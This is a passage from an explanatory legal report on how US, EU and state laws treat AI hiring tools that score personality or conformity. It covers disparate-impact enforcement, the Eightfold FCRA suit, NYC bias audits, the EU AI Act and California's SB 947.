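Private plaintiffs like Mobley matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC is therefore unlikely to pursue any part of the ACLU's charges against Aon that rests on racial disparities alone.

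On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The office believes the guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the office's view that unequal results should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

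This would exclude most cases in which an employer rejects a group while selecting for something else. Suppose Black applicants fail a test of rule-following at twice the rate of white applicants, and the employer bought the test only to reduce theft. *Griggs* requires the employer to justify the test, but under the opinion the applicants would first need evidence pointing to a racial motive.

According to the National Law Review, the opinion also requires plaintiffs to show that a practice is unreasonable, and it rejects the EEOC's guidelines on studies that validate tests. Its position on the burden of proof is the more doubtful of the two, because the 1991 law explicitly requires the employer to demonstrate that the practice is job-related.

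Three weeks later, on 30 June, the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). But neither the agency nor the Justice Department can repeal a statute. *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, an analysis by another law firm, AGG, notes that applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves unless courts decide otherwise. The opinion poses less of a threat to disability claims because it deals with Title VII, while the ADA separately addresses tests that screen out people with disabilities.

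Applicants who sue on their own have to pay for lawyers and statisticians, and they usually see the vendor's data only after a judge has let the case proceed. Even then, the data may lack information they need, such as ages, which were missing in the Workday case.

States can fill some of the gap. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). If higher courts agree with Lin's June ruling, a rejected applicant in Ohio could also use California's law against a vendor that runs its software from California.

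### Whether a hidden score is a consumer report

A claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 does not have to involve a protected group. Besides debts, a "consumer report" under the act can include information about a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics" that a company supplies to help an employer decide whether to hire her. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must also give her a copy so that she has a chance to correct mistakes.

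In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. One of them, Erin Kistler, has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. She applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant, which applicants could not see or dispute.

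Match Score's developers described it as rating how well a résumé suits a position. Kistler and Bhaumik, citing a post by an Eightfold engineer, say it also compares an applicant with hiring managers and with high-performing employees in the role, and considers whether her previous companies resemble the new one. They allege that Eightfold's reports draw on culture fit and on predictions about personality. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". If the allegations are true, Match Score could produce conformity as a by-product of favouring people who resemble the existing staff.

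In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it sells software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). It has also denied collecting data from social media, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

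Much therefore depends on where the data comes from. A program that only reads the résumé an employer received is hard to distinguish from the employer's own filing system, while one that adds outside information looks more like a background-check company. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources and allows the company to infer an applicant's "attitudes" and "predispositions".

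Federal guidance from 2024 supported their position. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that a company might count as a reporting agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, but a court can still read the 1970 law the same way.

The case has moved from a California state court to a federal one, and Mills still treated the main question as open on 1 October 2026. The federal law allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could receive between $10 million and $100 million. A similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000 for individual suits, but not for class actions.

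A victory would give applicants information but would not change which traits employers are allowed to prefer. A woman who learned that a program had labelled her a poor team player could dispute the label if it came from someone else's profile, but the employer could still reject her for it if it was accurate.

### Video interviews as lie detectors

Massachusetts law comes closer to banning honesty scores. Employers there may not use a lie detector on applicants, and job applications must carry a notice saying so. The state's definition of a lie detector includes both devices and written examinations that purport to detect deception or assess a person's honesty. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act does not cover written tests.

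Brendan Baker, who had applied to CVS in 2021, sued the company under this law in a proposed class action. CVS had asked him to record a HireVue interview with questions about integrity, including what the word meant to him. He alleged that software then analysed his facial expressions and voice to help score him, and that HireVue promised in its marketing to reveal whether applicants were honest. His application had not included the notice. CVS argued that he had no right to sue over the missing notice, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024.

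Baker and CVS settled later that year, so the court never decided whether a scored video interview is a lie detector. HireVue had announced in 2021 that it no longer analysed faces. Baker's theory could still apply to software that scores honesty from an applicant's words, and perhaps to written integrity tests. It would not apply to a test of agreeableness or cooperation that is not presented as a measure of honesty.

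### Where the law protects belief

Some laws protect beliefs and would help an applicant whose test result reflected her politics or religion. Federal law protects religious belief. The First Amendment also limits political tests for government jobs, as in the case over the federal loyalty question, but it does not bind private employers. Some state, local and foreign laws do.

| Place | What the law protects | How far it might help an independent-minded applicant |
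|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Belonging to or endorsing a political party | Only if the test disfavoured supporters of a party |
| Seattle | Political ideology, including ideas about government | If the test asked for her views on government |
| California | Political activities and affiliations | If the employer used the test to control employees' politics |
| Great Britain | Religion and serious philosophical beliefs | If her independence came from a coherent belief about an important part of life |
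| Northern Ireland | Religious belief and political opinion | If the test disfavoured people with her political opinion |

Almost all of these laws protect what someone believes, rather than how readily they argue. A socialist or a libertarian could have a claim if a test scored them lower for their politics, but someone scored lower for objecting to bad plans, whoever proposes them, probably would not.

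Applicants have used such protections against a personality test, though it was on paper. Wiggleton-Little and Callender recount that in the 1960s a Senate subcommittee found the true-or-false statement "Christ performed miracles" in tests of government employees. Thirty-five members of Congress backed a bill against using the MMPI to screen people for federal jobs, but the bill failed. Two decades later, Target was giving similar questions to applicants for store security guard jobs in California. Its test had 704 true-or-false statements, including some about religion and sexual orientation. A consulting firm used the answers to rate each applicant on five traits, including the tendency to follow established rules.

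In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson* (1991), a suit against Target's parent company, a California appeals court ruled that the questions about religion and sexual orientation violated applicants' right to privacy and the state's employment laws. The question about sexual orientation violated a ban on controlling employees' political activities, because California's courts had treated openly identifying as gay as political activity. Target argued that it needed emotionally stable guards. The court accepted that aim but found that Target had not shown how a person's religion or sexual orientation was relevant to emotional stability.

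The decision lost its force as a precedent when the state's supreme court agreed to review it, and Target settled in 1993 before the review took place. The appeals court had objected to intrusive questions but had not barred employers from preferring people who follow rules, so Target could have removed those questions and kept the rating.

The guards could read the statements they had to answer, but when a program infers an applicant's personality from a video or an online profile, she sees no question about religion or politics to object to. To bring a similar claim, she would first need to find out what the program had inferred and which data it had used. Kistler and Bhaumik are seeking this kind of information under credit-reporting law.

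## What regulators require and forbid

Most lawsuits over personality tests begin after an employer has turned someone down, but regulators can also set rules that apply before an employer uses a tool. The European Union bans some conformity scores, requires testing or disclosure for others, and leaves the rest unregulated. American states and cities mostly require disclosure, and any tests they require compare groups such as men and women. None of the main EU or American laws bans a score just because it favours people who go along with others.

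### What the EU AI Act already bans

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Its first bans, three of which affect screening, have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

In the European Union, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this ban as protecting job applicants as well as employees, but only against inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a style of typing. An employer would break the ban by using software to detect irritation in an applicant's voice, but not by using it to detect the same irritation in a written transcript, because a transcript is not biometric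 data.

The Act also forbids using biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, trade union membership, religious or philosophical belief, race, sex life or sexual orientation. A vendor therefore may not sell software that guesses from applicants' faces whether they belong to a union. The list does not include personality traits such as agreeableness or readiness to argue, so a personality score from a photograph probably falls outside this ban.

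The third ban covers some kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time on their social behaviour or personality. A rating is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. If a company spent years collecting a man's social media posts, lowered his rating for attending protests and sold the rating to employers, that could well be illegal, because the posts had nothing to do with any job. A rating from a single interview, which the employer uses only to fill that job, would almost certainly not be illegal under this ban.

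The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for defence or national security, so a European intelligence service could score its recruits' loyalty without breaking the Act.

### High-risk duties and their postponement

The Act classes most other screening software as "high-risk", which makes it legal but subject to checks. This category includes AI for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotions and dismissals, as well as AI for school and university admissions, marking and exam monitoring. A vendor can claim an exemption for software that does a narrow clerical task, but not for software that profiles people, so software that scores personality would not qualify. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

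Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and state how accurate it is. Vendors of employment and education software check their own compliance, without an outside inspector. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the system, and must also monitor its performance, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used. Public bodies, including state universities, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

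None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and education. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

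Some tools will escape the duties for longer. Under the grace period described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if a vendor puts a personality test on the EU market before the deadline, the duties generally apply only once the vendor significantly changes the test's design. This gives vendors a reason to release products in 2027 and then avoid changing them, even to fix faults.

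### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, so applicants already have some protection before the AI Act's deadline. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

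In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The ruling weakened a defence that employers might use, that software only produces a score and a recruiter makes the decision. The same reasoning would probably cover a hiring test if recruiters almost always rejected applicants with a red score. The US government's personnel office took nearly the opposite view in its August 2026 memo, under which an official's review can take a tool out of the strictest category.

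Article 9 restricts the use of data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or health. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court held that the restriction also covers data that reveals these things indirectly. If a program estimated an applicant's union sympathies from her interview answers, the employer could be handling sensitive data even though she never mentioned a union. The employer could ask for her explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse an employer. A low score for agreeableness is different because it reveals no particular belief.

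These restrictions can also make it harder to find out whether a tool is biased, since an auditor may need the same sensitive data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act therefore allow more companies, including employers that use high-risk systems, to use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An employer could perhaps use this permission to check whether a test gives union members lower scores, a comparison that American audits don't include.

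### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city counts software as doing this only if its score is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer that gives equal weight to a score and an interviewer's opinion can avoid the law.

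An employer that is covered must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median and works out what share of each group scored above it:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest share for any group

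Suppose 180 of 400 women and 320 of 600 men score above the median on a test. The shares are 45% and 53%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.84. The auditor calculates the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the test, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

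In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. An employer that ignores the law may therefore run less risk than one that publishes an embarrassing audit. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so this may change.

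### Illinois, Colorado and California

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate against protected groups, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a generally pro-business group. Under an older Illinois law, employers must get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a recorded video interview, and must first explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates. The applicant can refuse, but the law does not require the employer to assess them another way.

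Colorado's 2024 act, the broadest state law of its kind, would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in jobs, education and other areas. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

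California has come closest to a rule about dissent with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Some accounts confuse it with SB 7, a similar bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025 as too broad (Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025)).

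The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". This would apply if a warehouse used software to predict which employees were about to organise and then dismissed them. The clause's effect on hiring is uncertain. The law defines an "employee" as someone the employer employs but does not define "worker", so a court would have to decide whether the clause protects a rejected applicant. Another clause bars employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights law. That could cover rejecting union supporters with software, although courts may leave such cases to the federal labour board.

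SB 947 also requires a human to corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision if the employer relied mainly on software. The reviewer can use managers' evaluations or colleagues' reviews. If a program wrongly flags an employee as difficult because she often objects, and her manager's evaluation also calls her difficult, the reviewer could confirm the mistake. This rule does not cover hiring. The penalty is $500 per violation, and legislators removed a provision that would have let workers themselves sue.

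A second new law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. An earlier draft would also have banned tools that infer whether workers are engaging in protected activity, such as organising. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection grouped such inference with other "scientifically questionable practices", but CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that legislators dropped that ban.

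California completed two sets of regulations in 2025 that give job applicants more help, both mentioned in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. The Civil Rights Council's rules forbid employers to use AI to discriminate against protected groups, and their examples of automated systems include tests of personality and "cultural fit". The state privacy agency's rules require companies to notify people before software makes important decisions about them, and in some cases to let them opt out.

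| Rule | What it requires in hiring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Annual comparison of results by race and sex, and notice | In force |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendments | Notice, and no discriminatory use | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, records and human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, civil rights rules | No discriminatory use | In force since October 2025 |
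| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, and sometimes an opt-out | Companies must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Little that clearly covers applicants | Starts 1 July 2027 |

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then tried to curb state regulation without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results.

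An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one. Elon Musk's company x.AI had challenged the original act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the new law less than three weeks later. Federal pressure was probably not the only reason, since technology companies had complained about the cost during several years of negotiation, which Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes. The lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Congress has not passed a law that overrides state rules on AI in hiring.

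### One tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a hotel chain uses the same automated video interview to recruit receptionists in Paris, New York and Denver. Applicants are asked about a time they disagreed with a manager. Software estimates how likely each applicant is to challenge managers, marks down those who seem likely to, and ranks everyone. Recruiters look only at the top half.

In Paris, the chain is already breaking the AI Act if the software reaches its estimate by detecting anger in applicants' faces or voices. The vendor could avoid the ban by analysing only the transcript. The chain would still have to follow the GDPR, and because no recruiter looks at the bottom half of applicants, they could argue that a computer alone rejected them. From December 2027, the vendor would also have to document the tool's accuracy and check it for bias, unless the grace period applied. The chain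 could then continue to mark down people who challenge managers, provided it did so openly and under human supervision.

Local Law 144 applies in New York because the ranking decides who gets any attention. The chain must publish the impact ratios and tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand which characteristics the tool assesses. It might describe the characteristic as "teamwork". The audit would not calculate a ratio for dissenters. In the earlier example where the score correlated at −0.40 with readiness to dissent, about 20% of strong dissenters passed, compared with 52% of everyone else. That is an impact ratio of 0.38. For a protected group, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The same tool could have a perfect ratio of 1 for men and women.

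In Denver, SB 26-189 requires the chain to give notice, keep records and provide for human review from 1 January 2027. A reviewer might reverse the rejection of an applicant whose answer the software misunderstood. The reviewer is less likely to do so if the software understood the answer correctly, because the chain does not want people who challenge managers, a preference that none of the three places forbids.

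### Whether any rule requires proof that a score works

Equal pass rates do not show that a test is useful. A program that picked receptionists at random would do very well in a New York audit, because it would pass men and women at almost the same rate, but it would not predict how well they would do the job. Federal discrimination law requires employers to show that a test relates to the job only after an applicant has shown that it excludes a protected group at a higher rate, so an employer whose test passes those groups at equal rates never has to produce a validity study.

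The AI Act will require a system to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. A vendor that says its product predicts job performance should therefore need evidence about performance. But if the vendor says only that the product estimates how likely someone is to challenge a manager, it could meet the requirement by showing that the estimate is accurate, without showing that people who challenge managers are worse receptionists. The technical standards meant to make the requirement more precise are among those behind schedule.

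California's privacy rules give employers an incentive to check whether their hiring software works and whether it discriminates. A company that lets software replace human judgement in hiring must normally allow applicants to opt out. It doesn't have to if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. But the rules set no minimum correlation between the software's scores and job performance, and a company can avoid them by having a person make the decision.

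France's rule is more direct. Its labour code has long required that methods of assessing applicants be relevant to their purpose, and that the information an employer asks for have a direct and necessary link to the job. An applicant to a Paris hotel could argue that her willingness to challenge a manager has no such link to greeting guests. The hotel could answer that guests suffer when staff argue, and the code does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

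Small employers would struggle to meet a general duty to prove validity. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 780 employees, and few hotels, for example, have that many receptionists. Vendors could pool results from many clients instead, but a trait that helps in one workplace may hurt in another, so the pooled result might be wrong for a particular hotel.

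### Industry objections on cost and trade secrets

Businesses object to the existing rules mainly because of cost. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties. Mills reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems. A vendor with 100 client employers could spread this across them at roughly €240 to €400 each, but a start-up with two clients could not.

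Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. This objection is weaker for tools that score personality than it may be for other systems. A careful vendor should examine the data and measure accuracy anyway, and an employer that cannot learn how accurate a test is has little basis for buying it. The required paperwork is harder to defend if nobody reads it.

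Colorado's new law also voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory use of automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor that sells a biased test therefore cannot use its contract to make the employer pay for the vendor's part in the discrimination.

Vendors also treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets, and say that publishing them would help competitors and let applicants game the test. The worry about gaming is reasonable, because an applicant who knew that the hotel's software marked down people who challenge managers would choose a story in which she gave way. But most of the rules do not require disclosure of the formula. New York requires disclosure of group results and the characteristics a tool assesses, and Illinois requires a general explanation.

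The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the conflict in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A rejected applicant in Paris could use the same right to learn that the hotel had marked her down for disagreeing with a manager, if a computer had in effect made the decision.
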